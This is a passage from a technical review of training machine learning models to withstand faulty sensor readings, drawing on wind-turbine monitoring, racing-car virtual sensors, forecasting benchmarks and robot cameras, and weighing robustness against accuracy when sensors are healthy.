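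This case also differs from a bias or a drift because a missing value is obvious, so the software can set the mask to 0 without a detector. But masking the signals does not restore monitoring of the gearbox, because there were no temperature readings to compare with the estimates.

### Finding damaged gearboxes and generators

A model that always gives the same output is unaffected by sensor faults but useless for monitoring. Chesterman and colleagues therefore checked whether their networks still responded to real damage. The operators supplied a list of 22 failures, nine in gearboxes and 13 in generators. Most of the gearbox failures came from damaged bearings. The generator failures involved short circuits, which affect the temperature readings only indirectly.

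The team counted an hour as anomalous if at least about 195 of the 200 networks predicted a lower temperature than the sensor measured. For each sensor, they divided the share of anomalous hours in the 90 days before the failure by the share in the first 30 days after the previous major failure, or after the turbine entered service. They took the highest ratio among the sensors on the failed component. A ratio above 2 counted as a strong detection, and one above 1.25 as marginal.

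| Component | Strong | Marginal | Missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox | 7 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Generator | 8 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Both | 15 | 5 | 2 | 22 |

The ratios ranged from 0.98 to 43.59. The share of anomalous hours in one generator began to rise about 18 months before it failed, and a bearing temperature in one gearbox began to rise about three months before failure. Warnings this early would give an operator time to plan a repair. According to *Replies to RC2*, Chesterman's response to another referee, the operator could not previously predict these failures.

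Finding 20 of 22 failures is promising, but the study does not report the same ratio for periods that ended without a failure, so it gives no matching false alarm rate. Taking the highest ratio also makes detection easier. The gearbox in the first wind farm has eight temperature sensors. If each sensor's ratio had a one-in-five chance of exceeding 1.25 without any damage, and the sensors were independent, at least one would exceed it 83% of the time. Sensors on the same gearbox are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be substantial.

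False alarms would be hard to count in these data. Chesterman explains in *Replies to comments RC1* that the operator chose the 22 failures for their economic importance and that the list is incomplete. Other problems may also have raised the temperatures. One gearbox bearing, for instance, had an unexplained rise in anomalies more than three years before the failure.

### No model trained without masks

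The study also does not show how much the masks contributed to finding the failures. The team did not test a conventional autoencoder on the same 22 cases, or report how many of the failures coincided with a sensor fault. A conventional autoencoder might also have found most of the failures.

During open review of the preprint *Sensor-Error-Robust Normal Behavior Modeling for Wind Turbine Failure Prediction*, a referee noted that it lacked comparisons. In *Replies to RC2*, Chesterman answers that running the network with every sensor visible "corresponds more or less to the vanilla autoencoder" (an ordinary one) and leaves a wider comparison to future work.

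These networks differ from an ordinary autoencoder, which sees every sensor throughout training, because they saw only about half the sensors in each example. With 34 signals, each hidden with a probability of one half, all of them would be visible in about one training example in 17 billion. The networks may have learned to rely less on any single sensor, which would reduce spillover, or they may respond less predictably to a full set of readings. Determining whether masked training makes an unflagged fault more or less harmful would require a comparison with a model trained without masks.

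The networks' average error on healthy data was below 1 °C in most cases and about 1.5 °C for the generators in the fourth wind farm. They therefore cope well with a full set of healthy readings, but a network can achieve this low error partly by copying each sensor's own reading, which is part of the input.

### Someone still has to find the fault

Chesterman and colleagues manually chose which sensors to hide from the networks. They first ran the networks with every sensor visible and looked for unusual patterns in the residuals. Together with the operators, they judged which patterns came from sensor faults and recorded the turbine, the sensor, and the start and end of each fault. They then used this log to set the masks for the second run. Their purpose was to predict component failures despite sensor faults, and *Replies to comments RC1* explicitly rejects one referee's reading of the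 paper as a method for detecting faulty sensors.

The team knew from the complete log when each fault began and could hide the sensor from that moment, an advantage the networks would not have in daily use. In live monitoring, spillover continues until someone notices the fault, and noticing a slow drift could take months. The logged cases probably also overrepresent obvious faults. If a network copied most of a small bias into its estimate, the residual would barely change, and the fault might never have been logged.

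An automatic detector could set the mask instead, for example by hiding the worst sensor and rechecking the rest. It could also help other models trained to cope with missing sensors, such as the virtual sensors that Brandt and colleagues trained with randomly hidden inputs.

If the detector misses a faulty sensor, spillover continues. If it hides a healthy sensor on a healthy machine, the other estimates should change little. The most dangerous mistake is to hide an overheating bearing's correct reading, because that removes the most direct evidence of the damage. Related temperatures might still reveal the damage, but Chesterman and colleagues did not test this case.

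## Does training on some faults protect against others?

The wind turbine networks were trained with half of their readings hidden, but a false reading that stayed visible still distorted their other estimates. *From Faults to Features* (Brandt et al.) gives a general explanation. A reading with bias, drift or added noise still partly reflects the machine's behavior, unlike a masked one, so it remains out of distribution for a model trained only with masks.

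Adding biases to the training inputs helps a detector handle biases, but engineers cannot simulate every fault a sensor might develop. Corrupted-input training therefore also needs to give some protection against faults it did not include.

### Why protection may not carry over

Suppose training for the three thermometers replaces one reading at a time with that sensor's mean, which is 0. When the true deviation is 2, the network may receive (0, 2, 2) and should output 2 for every sensor. It would always get the right answer by taking the median, or by ignoring a reading of exactly 0 when the other two agree on another value and averaging the rest.

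If sensor 1 now develops a bias of −1, the readings are (1, 2, 2). The median is still 2, but the averaging rule leaves out only readings of exactly 0, so it averages all three and gives 1.67. Neither rule made any errors in training, so the training does not favor the median.

Training on biases would eliminate that averaging rule, but the network could still learn other imperfect rules. Suppose it receives readings from three moments at once, while the true deviation rises from 0 to 1 to 2. It could correct a biased sensor by averaging that sensor's difference from the other two over the three moments, then subtracting the average from each of its readings. This removes any constant bias but fails when the sensor is stuck, because the corrected readings still don't rise.

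| Fault in sensor 1 | Its readings | Estimate after subtracting the average difference | Estimate from the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias of 3 | 3, 4, 5 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Stuck at 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 2 |

Protection against an untrained fault therefore depends on which of several equally successful rules the network has learned.

Protection against other faults also depends on how much data the network receives at once. If a network processes each hour separately, as the wind turbine networks did, a bias, a drift and a stuck value each appear in its input as a single wrong number. Its training therefore has to cover the right sizes of error and numbers of faulty sensors, but not how a fault develops over time. If the network receives a longer stretch of data, how the fault develops matters too.

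### Pretraining with simulated faults

Brandt and colleagues wanted a virtual sensor for a car's sideways velocity that would keep working when its input sensors failed. They pretrained a network to restore altered sensor readings, then trained it to estimate the velocity.

The network receives one second of data from 11 sensors, with 20 readings from each. The program splits each batch into three parts and corrupts each part in a different way. In the table, x is a reading, measured in standard deviations from the sensor's mean.

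| Corruption | Altered reading |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0 |
| Bias | x + b, where b is a random constant between −3 and 3 for each sensor |
| Noise | x + e(t), where e(t) is new at every moment and has a standard deviation of 1 |

The program alters about a tenth of the readings, in blocks that last the full second on average, so that the network usually has to restore a sensor's readings from the other sensors rather than from that sensor's earlier readings. The loss sums the mean squared errors for the three corruptions and, like Fu and Yan's, counts only the altered readings.

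After pretraining, Brandt and colleagues keep the encoder, which turns the readings into an internal representation, and discard the part that restores the readings. They then train a small new output network to estimate the sideways velocity. They freeze the encoder's weights during this second stage, so the training cannot undo what the encoder has learned about faults.

They chose only three corruptions because they expect a bias to stand in for drift, outliers, clipping and scaling in short sequences. Drift that grows over weeks, for example, is practically constant within one second. They suggest that adding more fault types could help with longer sequences or slower sampling.

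### Tests on racing data

The test data came from a 1963 Corvette Grand Sport driven by experts at two racing events in 2013. Brandt and colleagues trained their network on recordings from one track and tested it on other recordings from that track and on recordings from the second track. They compared it with a network pretrained only on mean replacement (ordinary masking) and with one with no pretraining. In each test, they altered one sensor at a time.

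When sensors failed by reporting their mean, the mask-only network did best, as its training would suggest. But with a bias of one standard deviation on the unfamiliar track, it did worse than the network without pretraining. So training on missing readings can make a model more vulnerable to false ones. The network pretrained on all three corruptions was the most robust to bias on both tracks, but its advantage under added noise was small.

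It also did well when a sensor's readings doubled, although it had not been trained on scaled readings. Tests on the remaining faults in the standard list gave similar results. This network's results changed little when the training was repeated with ten random seeds (starting values for the random choices made in training), whereas the mask-only network's results on unfamiliar faults varied markedly.

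The scaling fault partly resembled the biases used in training. Doubling a reading adds an error equal to the reading. If the doubling acts on standardized readings, nearly all of these errors lie between −3 and 3, the same range as the training biases. The error changes with the reading, but often not by much within a second. Brandt and colleagues' comparison of training mixtures supports the idea that training on biases also helped with scaling, because networks pretrained without biases gave more variable results under both faults. The test shows that protection can extend to a fault with a different formula, but the errors in this case resembled those in training.

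Comparing the full method with the mask-only network is more informative than comparing it with the network without pretraining. The full method and the mask-only network both went through their training data 600 times in pretraining and 50 times afterwards, so the difference between them comes from the choice of corruption. The network without pretraining had seen no simulated faults, but it had also gone through its training data only 50 times, so its difference from the full method could come from either.

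### A race car with a failing sensor

Brandt and colleagues also tested their method in a modified Lexus LC 500 that drove itself around a test area. The network estimated the sideslip angle, the angle between the direction a car points and the direction it moves, and the controller used this estimate to steer. An error in the estimate could therefore change the car's movement and all later sensor readings. Adding faults to a recording cannot reproduce this effect.

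The team corrupted one wheel-speed sensor at a time by adding strong noise or a bias, or by replacing its readings with their mean. When the network had not been pretrained, the safety driver had to take over after a few seconds in the first attempt, and the car became unstable and crossed the virtual track limits in the second. With the pretrained network, the car followed a stable path under all three faults. Replacing the readings with their mean hardly affected even the network without pretraining, while a bias shifted its estimates substantially.

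The pretrained network did not cope with faults in the sensor for forward velocity, and the car became unstable. The other network, which ran in parallel without controlling the car, gave even worse estimates. The definition of the sideslip angle suggests why this sensor is so important:

β = arctan(sideways velocity / forward velocity).

A car moving forward at 20 m/s and sideways at 2 m/s has a sideslip angle of 5.7°. If the forward velocity wrongly reads 10 m/s, the calculated angle rises to 11.3°. The network has to learn this relationship between velocity and angle from data. Its training gave all sensors and faults equal weight, and Brandt and colleagues suggest that giving more weight to critical ones might help.

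The method's success also varies between applications. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt and colleagues retested it on nine datasets and found it the most robust of the tested methods under bias, drift and stuck values. Noise harmed it most, even though its training had included noise. On two datasets, some very mild faults made it no better than always guessing the average.

### Seven faults for training and eight for testing

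Windmann and colleagues separated training faults from test faults more strictly in their benchmark, SensorFault-Bench. Models may train on seven kinds of simulated fault, but the benchmark scores them on eight others. The table pairs the training and test faults that most resemble each other.

| Faults available for training | Similar faults in the test |
|---|---|
| Drift within the input window, linear or curved | Constant offset |
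| Gain of up to 2, constant or growing over time | Gain falling to as little as 0.25 |
| Clipping, abrupt or gradual | None |
| Short losses of data, filled with the last value | One or more stuck sensors; a gap in all sensors, filled with the last value |
| None | Noise; a single spike; readings stretched in time; readings compressed in time |

Windmann and colleagues call the constant offset "drift", although it would count as a bias in the usual list of sensor faults.

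The benchmark has four forecasting tasks. In two of them, the model predicts a single quantity six hours ahead, either fine-particle pollution at a site in Beijing or the power of a wind turbine at the Penmanshiel wind farm. In the other two, it predicts the readings of every input sensor 96 hours ahead, either seven sensors in an electricity transformer (the ETTh1 dataset) or 862 that measure traffic on Californian freeways. The program alters only the model's input and compares the forecast with the original future values.

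For a model f and a fault p, the degradation score is the error with the fault divided by the error on healthy inputs:

D(f, p) = (mean squared error with fault p) / (mean squared error with healthy inputs).

A score of 1 means the fault does no harm on average, and a score of 2 means it doubles the squared error. The program draws the severity at random between none and the maximum, so the score covers mild faults as well as strong ones. A model's overall score is its highest score on any of the eight faults, so a failure on one fault counts even if the model does well on the other seven.

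The score is a ratio, so it can rise even when the forecasts improve. TSMixer, one of the tested networks, had an error of 0.631 on healthy traffic data and 0.814 under its worst fault, a ratio of 1.29. After a form of robust training, the errors fell to 0.570 and 0.783, but the ratio rose to 1.37 because the healthy error fell more. Windmann and colleagues therefore report both errors alongside the score.

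### Small and inconsistent gains

Windmann and colleagues tested two relevant kinds of training. Fault augmentation adds the seven training faults to the healthy data. In adversarial training, the program searches for the small change to each training example's inputs that most increases the model's error, then trains the model on the changed example, without simulating any particular fault. The search uses projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the inputs in the direction that raises the error and pulls back any reading that has changed by more than a fixed limit.

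They applied each method to five neural networks and repeated the training with three random seeds. The table shows the average change in the degradation score for each seed. Negative numbers mean the faults did less harm.

| Dataset | Fault augmentation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing air | −0.039, −0.218, +0.009 | −0.136, −0.341, −0.170 |
| Penmanshiel turbine | −0.019, +0.043, −0.052 | −0.059, −0.033, −0.103 |
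| Transformer | −0.001, −0.003, −0.003 | 0.000, +0.002, −0.001 |
| Traffic | −0.025, −0.009, −0.043 | +0.023, +0.023, +0.009 |

Fault augmentation reduced degradation with all three seeds on the traffic and transformer data, though the reduction on the transformer data was negligible. On the other two datasets, it reduced degradation with some seeds and increased it with others.

Even on the traffic data, the gain comes from a single network. PatchTST, a Transformer that processes the data in short segments, improved by 0.174, 0.087 and 0.244 with the three seeds. With each seed, the other four networks became worse by about 0.01 on average. One of them, a recurrent network, became worse with every seed. So the traffic results show that fault augmentation can help a particular network, but not that it helps forecasting models in general.

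PatchTST also explains much of the variation on the Beijing data. Without it, the average changes were −0.033, −0.018 and −0.029, a small but consistent improvement. With the second seed, ordinary training produced a PatchTST model that was extremely sensitive to spikes, with a degradation score of 3.46 compared with 1.38 and 1.35 for the other seeds. Fault augmentation lowered the score to 2.45, which accounts for most of the large average gain.

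Errors on healthy data had not revealed the problem. Windmann and colleagues examined 14 versions of PatchTST from that seed whose errors on healthy validation data were within 3% of the best. Four had an average degradation score of 2.39 and the other ten averaged 1.33, although the two groups had almost the same average error on healthy test data. Engineers who choose a model by its accuracy on healthy data may therefore pick a fragile one by chance.

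Adversarial training did better than fault augmentation on the Beijing and Penmanshiel data, although it simulated no sensor faults. With the first seed on the Beijing data, it removed over a third of the average degradation, while fault augmentation removed about a tenth. On the traffic data, however, adversarial training increased the degradation score. The types of fault that did the most harm may explain this difference, though the experiment did not test that. Noise was among the most harmful faults in the Beijing and Penmanshiel data, and it changes many readings by moderate amounts, as adversarial training does. The worst faults in the traffic data were stuck sensors and missing data. A stuck reading can end up far from the true value, so training on small changes may be poor preparation for it.

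The most harmful type of fault also depends on what the model has to predict. Windmann and colleagues tested seven forecasting methods on the transformer data. When the methods had to predict all seven sensors 96 hours ahead, the worst fault for every method was either stuck sensors or missing data. When they had to predict only the oil temperature from the same inputs, the worst fault was either noise or a reduced gain. Training faults that suit a virtual sensor may therefore suit a reconstruction model, which outputs all the sensors, less well.

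### A forecasting model trained on other data

Using a foundation model may also protect against faults. Developers train these models on a large and varied collection of data so that others can use them without further training. Windmann and colleagues tested Chronos-2, a foundation model for forecasting.

On the Beijing and Penmanshiel data, Chronos-2 had the second-lowest degradation scores of the seven methods, 1.23 and 1.16. But its forecasts from healthy inputs were poor, with errors of 0.349 and 0.401, compared with 0.353 and 0.389 for repeating the last measured value. The low degradation scores are therefore not strong evidence of robustness, because a model that is already inaccurate has less accuracy to lose when sensors fail.

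On the other two datasets, Chronos-2 had the highest degradation scores, 1.45 on the transformer data and 1.91 on the traffic data. Its error on healthy traffic data was acceptable at 0.602, but rose to 1.150 under its worst fault. ModernTCN, the best network under faults, reached only 0.728. In this comparison, broad training on other data did not make up for a lack of preparation for sensor faults.

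### From black images to frozen ones

The largest gains on a fault not seen in training come from robotics. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) studied neural networks that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. One camera shows the whole scene and another sits on the robot's wrist. A failed camera may deliver a black image, or it may freeze and repeat the last image from before the fault.

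A black image is like a masked reading, since a working camera doesn't normally produce anything like it. A frozen image is like a stuck value and looks normal. When the wrist camera froze, the robot at first moved almost as it did with a working camera. Within about three seconds, as the image became outdated, its movements lost nearly all resemblance to normal ones.

Suh and colleagues trained the model π0.5 with one camera's image blacked out in 20% of the training examples, then tested it in simulation with that camera frozen from the start. The success rate rose from 2.7% to 53.0% with the scene camera frozen, and from 0% to 30.0% with the wrist camera frozen. These figures are for models that also received the positions of the robot's hand and fingers. With both cameras working, the original model succeeded in about 95% of attempts.

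Training on one fault partly protected the model against another. The model trained to handle a frozen scene camera succeeded in 94.7% of attempts when the camera went black instead.

The result seems to conflict with the racing tests, in which training on missing readings made a network worse at handling biases. One difference is that Suh and colleagues blacked out the same camera throughout each training run, then tested the model with a fault in that camera. The model could learn to depend less on that camera, which would help with any fault in it. The racing network had to handle a fault in any of its 11 sensors, so it could not learn to rely less on one in particular.

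The models trained with blackouts paid more attention to the working camera when the other went black. But when Suh and colleagues imposed a similar shift of attention on a model without blackout training, its success rate with a black scene camera rose only from 22.0% to 26.7%. Apparently the model also has to learn how to do the task with what the working camera shows.

A higher success rate did not always make the robot safer. When the wrist camera froze, blackout training reduced the share of steps in which a joint moved too fast from 2.9% to 0.4% for models without information about the robot's own position. But it also increased the share of steps with unintended contact with other objects from 5.9% to 10.0%.

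### What carries over to anomaly detection

None of these studies tested an anomaly detector. They measured errors in forecasts and virtual sensors or a robot's success, so they provide only indirect evidence about detection, isolation and accommodation, and that evidence is stronger for some of these tasks than for others.

Accommodation is the closest match, because a virtual sensor and a replacement reading both have to give the correct value when some of the inputs are wrong. The main difference is that the racing network never received the quantity it had to estimate, whereas a reconstruction model usually receives the faulty reading it is supposed to replace. Either the model has to learn to discount that reading, or another procedure has to hide it.

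A model whose outputs change little under a new fault should also produce little spillover, which would help with isolation. But the studies report average errors, and a small average can hide a shift in one estimate large enough to make a healthy sensor look faulty.

The results provide the least evidence about detection. Detection does not require a good estimate, and a more accurate estimate does not guarantee a better detector. None of the studies set an alarm threshold or counted false alarms. Classifiers trained on labelled simulated faults have an additional difficulty because they have no label for a new type of fault.

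The tests also contained no process faults. Windmann and colleagues excluded them because a change in the machine would alter the future values the model has to predict, and a recording of normal operation does not contain those altered values. A model that has learned to correct any reading that disagrees with its neighbours may also change a true reading from an overheating bearing. Good results on sensor faults that were absent from training do not show whether the model avoids this mistake.

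### Simulated, recorded and falsified readings

Even when a model is tested on a type of fault it wasn't trained on, a formula generates the fault. Faults recorded from real sensors are harder to use for testing. When a real thermometer drifts, the true temperature usually isn't recorded, so nobody can calculate exactly how far off the model's replacement value was.

Windmann and colleagues set the limits of their simulated faults to make results comparable across datasets, rather than estimating them from how often or how badly sensors fail in practice. A fault of the same size in standard deviations can be serious for one instrument and ordinary for another. A model could do well on the benchmark and still fail on the few faults that are common in a particular plant.

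In real systems, a single cause may also affect many sensors. Windmann and colleagues mention a buoy on which a low battery voltage disturbed every temperature sensor. For most faults in their own tests, the program chooses the affected sensors at random. A failing power supply or data cable instead affects the sensors that share it, and these may be the ones a model uses to check each other.

There is some evidence that training on a few failed sensors helps when more of them fail. Shim, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Deep Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion using Fusion Weight Regularization and Target Learning*, trained networks to recognise activities such as walking and sitting from nine motion signals. The training examples had one or two failed signals, and the test examples had three to eight. An ordinary network recognised 72.9% of the activities correctly, and one designed to give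 failed signals less weight recognised 77.2%. A third of the examples had no fault, which raises both figures. The failed signals were independent random noise in both training and testing, so the experiment did not cover several sensors going wrong in the same way.

Windmann and colleagues recommend using their benchmark to screen models before use, then validating them on recorded faults from the system in question. They also suggest field studies to check whether models rank in the same order on simulated and recorded faults. If the rankings agreed, engineers could choose a model by simulation with more confidence, even if its exact errors differed in operation.

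Deliberately falsified readings are a harder problem, because an attacker can choose them to evade the detector. SensorFault-Bench excludes attacks designed against a particular model, since its faults have to be the same for every model. Adversarial training does not solve this problem, because in the benchmark it prepared forecasting models for small input changes that cause large errors, while an attacker trying to deceive an anomaly detector looks for large false changes that leave small residuals.

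An attacker who controls every sensor can easily find such changes. Suppose the true temperature at all three thermometers is 30 degrees above normal, and the attacker replaces their readings with a recording from a healthy day. The false readings agree with one another and match the training data, so the residuals stay small whether the model was trained on healthy data, masks or simulated faults. Only information that the attacker does not control, such as a separate thermometer or the machine's known load, could reveal the deception.

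## What does robustness to faulty readings cost when the sensors are healthy?

In most plants the sensors work most of the time, so a model that withstands faults also has to be accurate without them. In the linear example with three thermometers, training on corrupted inputs made the model less sensitive to a fault but left an error on healthy readings. Brandt and colleagues measured this trade-off in nonlinear models in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*. Their benchmark, MuViS-C, extends *MuViS* (2026), which compared virtual sensors only on healthy inputs.

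### Nine datasets, ten faults and three measures

In each of the nine datasets, a model estimates one quantity from a short window of other readings. The quantities are two kinds of particle pollution in Beijing, a person's heart rate, the charge of a battery, a chemical concentration in a simulated plant, the temperature of a car tyre and, in three datasets, the sideways velocity of a racing car.

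The test program alters one input channel at a time. It applies ten faults: bias, noise, outliers, a stuck value, and two versions each of drift, scaling and clipping. Each fault has 20 severities, from 0.05 to 1. At severity 1, a bias is three standard deviations of the channel's normal variation. The tyre data have 11 channels, so each model goes through 10 × 11 × 20 = 2,200 tests on that dataset.

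Brandt and colleagues measure error by the root mean squared error (RMSE) and summarize the tests in three ways:

- The average error under faults is the mean RMSE over all faults, channels and severities.
- The relative error is that average divided by the model's clean error. A value of 1 means that faults do no harm on average.
- The crossing severity is the lowest severity at which any fault in any channel makes the model no better than always guessing the mean of the training data.

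The same models can rank in opposite order by average error and by relative error. The table compares ModernTCN, a convolutional network, with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.

| | Clean error | Average error under faults | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, ModernTCN | 2.41 | 5.27 | 2.19 |
| Heart rate, XGBoost | 9.51 | 12.38 | 1.30 |
| Tyre temperature, ModernTCN | 2.36 | 11.39 | 4.84 |
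| Tyre temperature, XGBoost | 3.74 | 4.44 | 1.19 |

Faults more than double ModernTCN's error on heart rate, but it is still more accurate with a faulty sensor than XGBoost is with healthy ones. On tyre temperature, ModernTCN is more accurate than XGBoost when the sensors are healthy but much less accurate when there are faults.

Over all nine datasets, ModernTCN had the lowest clean error and the highest relative error, 2.112. The low clean error partly explains the high relative error, which is a ratio like the degradation score in the previous section. But accurate models can also become worse in absolute terms. *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 forecasting models with faults placed where the forecast depends most on the input, and the model with the second-lowest clean error became the worst.

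### Three defences on one transformer

Brandt and colleagues then tried three defences on the same network, a Transformer called TST. It was about average on healthy data and among the most fragile under faults.

In sensor dropout, the training program keeps a random set of channels for each example and sets the others to zero, which is their mean after standardization. Adversarial training works as in the previous section's forecasting benchmark and here uses a mixture of healthy and altered examples. The third defence is the pretraining on simulated faults that Brandt and colleagues developed for racing cars.

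The table gives geometric means over the nine datasets, because the datasets have different units. The clean error and the error under faults are each a multiple of the undefended network's value.

| Defence | Clean error | Relative error | Average error under faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.716 | 1.00 |
| Sensor dropout | 1.27 | 1.482 | 1.10 |
| Adversarial training | 1.33 | 1.253 | 0.97 |
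| Fault pretraining | 1.20 | 1.272 | 0.89 |

All three defences lowered the relative error but raised the average clean error. Sensor dropout cut the relative error by 14% but raised the clean error by 27%, so its average error under faults rose by about 10% (0.86 × 1.27 ≈ 1.1). Adversarial training had the lowest relative error of any model in the benchmark, but its higher error on healthy data offset nearly all of that gain.

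These figures come from one training run per model and dataset, so the published confidence intervals reflect the choice of test data but not random variation between training runs. That variation made a large difference for one network in the forecasting benchmark.

### Why sensor dropout costs so much

Mena, Arenas and Dengel (2024) introduced sensor dropout in *Increasing the Robustness of Model Predictions to Missing Sensors in Earth Observation*. They also found that it made predictions worse when every sensor worked. The share of variation that the model explained (R²) fell from 0.917 to 0.525 on an air pollution task and from 0.714 to 0.655 for vegetation moisture. They suspected this was because the model was rarely trained on the full set of sensors.

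The full set of channels is even rarer in MuViS-C. The program chooses among all non-empty sets of channels with equal probability, so with C channels the full set appears on average once in 2^C − 1 examples. That is once in 511 for the pollution data, with nine channels, and once in 8.6 billion for the chemical plant data, with 33.

The rarity of complete inputs in training can't be the whole explanation. The heart rate data have only six channels, so one in 63 training examples includes them all, yet the clean error rose by 75%, while in the chemical plant it did not change. A likelier cause is how much the estimate depends on a single sensor. Heart rate comes mainly from an optical pulse sensor, which was masked in about half of the training examples. The network therefore had to learn to estimate heart rate from motion and skin temperature, a skill that helps little when the pulse sensor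 works.

Mena and colleagues found that accuracy with all sensors present tended to fall as the dropout rate rose, so hiding fewer sensors during training should preserve more of that accuracy. But a lower rate also limits the protection against missing sensors. In *MuteBench*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested medical models with missing channels and found that dropout training protected reliably only up to the highest dropout rate used in training.

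Sensor dropout also didn't help with every fault. It reduced the network's relative error from 2.53 to 1.73 when a sensor was stuck at one value, but the error rose slightly under noise, from 1.84 to 1.89, and under outliers, from 1.34 to 1.37. Masked training had similarly left the racing network vulnerable to false readings.

### The cost depends on the settings and the data

In the forecasting benchmark, Windmann and colleagues found that adversarial training barely affected accuracy on clean data, even on the two datasets where it clearly helped, Beijing and Penmanshiel. It changed the average clean error on those datasets by between −0.006 and +0.004, compared with network errors of around 0.3.

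Windmann and colleagues chose the settings that gave the lowest error on healthy validation data. Brandt and colleagues expected that rule to select the weakest perturbations, so they used a score that combined robustness and accuracy. Their 33% higher error on clean data therefore reflects one choice of settings, and an engineer could choose milder training. The two studies also used different tasks and networks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the settings.

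Even in MuViS-C, adversarial training slightly lowered the clean error on tyre temperature and both pollution tasks, which have the three smallest training sets. The perturbations may have kept the network from overfitting so few examples. On tyre temperature, adversarial training also reduced the average error under faults from 8.17 to 4.57. On heart rate, by contrast, all three defences raised the clean error by at least 75%.

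Some of the accuracy that fault pretraining loses on healthy sensors may be due to its frozen encoder, which never adapts to the quantity it helps to estimate, rather than to the simulated faults. Pretraining the same encoder without simulated faults and then freezing it would show how much accuracy freezing loses.

Windmann and colleagues also tested averaging the forecasts of several networks. This lowered the mean error on clean data for all four datasets with every seed, and the error under the worst fault in 11 of 12 cases, but it takes more computing time.

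Reversible instance normalization made the networks more accurate on clean data but less robust to faults. This common technique rescales each input window by its own mean and spread, then reverses the scaling on the forecast. On the traffic data, it lowered the clean error by 0.063 and raised the error under the worst fault by 0.071 with the first seed. A false reading changes the mean and spread of its window, which probably carries the error directly into the forecast.

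### Decision trees without any defence

XGBoost had a relative error of 1.281 with no defence, close to that of the best defended networks. Its clean error was 9% higher than the undefended Transformer's. CatBoost, another method that combines decision trees, had a relative error of 1.385 and a clean error 2% lower than the Transformer's. Switching from that Transformer to CatBoost would on average have improved both accuracy and robustness, though ModernTCN was still more accurate than either on healthy data.

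Brandt and colleagues did not test why the trees did so well, but the trees' structure may explain it. A decision tree compares readings with fixed thresholds, so an extreme value can do only limited harm. If the threshold for a bearing is 65 °C, for example, false readings of 70 °C and 700 °C have the same effect. The tree models also treat every reading in the window as a separate input, and an outlier changes only a few of the 440 inputs in a racing window (22 channels at 20 moments). XGBoost did have the lowest relative error of all models under outliers and noise. Under a stuck value, which affects the whole window, its relative error was 1.63.

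The same thresholds make trees respond poorly to true readings outside the training range. In a test reported in *Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026), one input had a genuine reading of 15.3, about twice its training maximum. XGBoost's R² fell to −12 and −113 on two of the quantities it predicted. An R² below zero is worse than predicting the mean every time. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), tree models estimated the heating needs of buildings with more window area than any in training. Their predictions stopped rising at the edge of the training data, and their uncertainty ranges contained the true value in about 2% of cases.

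Decision trees also lose accuracy when they are trained to be more robust. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports that accuracy fell consistently as the training allowed for larger input changes.

### The worst fault

An average over thousands of tests can hide a single fault that makes a model useless. Every model in MuViS-C became no better than guessing the mean on at least one dataset.

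The undefended Transformer reached that level at the lowest severity, 0.05, on all three racing datasets. With fault pretraining, it never reached that level on the racing or battery data, even at full severity. XGBoost had a good average but still reached that level on the racing data at severities between 0.10 and 0.15.

On heart rate and the chemical plant, however, the pretrained network did no better than guessing the mean at severity 0.05. Stuck sensors could explain this. A bias of severity 0.05 shifts the reading by only 0.15 standard deviations, but a stuck value of the same severity removes all of the sensor's information, because the reading stays fixed just above its mean.

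On the chemical plant, the network's error was only 9% below that of guessing the mean even with healthy sensors, compared with 20% for the undefended network. Replacing one channel by its mean raised the network's error by 13% on average, enough to make it worse than guessing the mean. So a low crossing severity can reflect poor accuracy on healthy data as much as sensitivity to faults. Overall, the differences in crossing severity between the models were not statistically significant.

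### When the faulty channel is known

Brandt and colleagues also tested what happens when a detector has already found the faulty channel and the program replaces that channel's readings with their mean from the training data. The table compares the relative error with and without this replacement.

| Model | Fault left in the input | Channel replaced by its mean |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no defence | 1.716 | 1.718 |
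| Transformer, sensor dropout | 1.482 | 1.034 |
| Transformer, adversarial training | 1.253 | 1.275 |
| Transformer, fault pretraining | 1.272 | 1.208 |
| XGBoost | 1.281 | 1.358 |
| CatBoost | 1.385 | 1.500 |

Sensor dropout had the lowest relative error on every dataset, because it was trained on the same fault as in the test, a channel replaced by its mean. Its absolute error was also the lowest on average, 24% below the undefended network's, even though its error on clean data was high.

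Replacing the faulty reading with a constant made no difference on average for the undefended network and made the tree models perform worse. Many of the simulated faults are mild, and a slightly biased reading is more informative to these models than a constant. Finding the faulty sensor therefore does little to help a virtual sensor unless the virtual sensor has been trained to handle the replacement.

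An operator with a good fault detector could avoid most of the accuracy lost when sensors are healthy by keeping two models. The ordinary model runs while every sensor works, and the model trained with sensor dropout takes over when the detector flags a channel. Brandt and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and their test assumes a detector that never makes a mistake. If the detector misses a fault, the ordinary model runs on false data. A false alarm does less harm, since it only means using the less accurate model for a while.

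### When to accept a higher clean error

The answer depends partly on how often sensors fail, which varies widely. In *Sensor Faults*, Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan searched the records of environmental sensor networks for spikes, noisy periods and constant readings. These faults affected less than 0.01% of the samples in one six-month record and close to 20% in a three-month one. The figures leave out calibration errors such as a steady offset, which are harder to find. For a model with many inputs, it also matters how often at least one of them is wrong. If each of 20 sensors is independently faulty 1% of the time, at least one is faulty 18% of the time.

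The following calculation is only an illustration. It assumes that one sensor is faulty for a fraction p of the time, that the faults resemble those in MuViS-C, and that harm is proportional to the error:

expected error = (1 − p) × clean error + p × average error under faults.

The table applies this formula to the benchmark averages, with the undefended Transformer's clean error set to 1. The fault frequencies are invented.

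| Model | p = 1% | p = 20% | p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no defence | 1.01 | 1.14 | 1.43 |
| Transformer, sensor dropout | 1.28 | 1.39 | 1.64 |
| Transformer, adversarial training | 1.33 | 1.39 | 1.53 |
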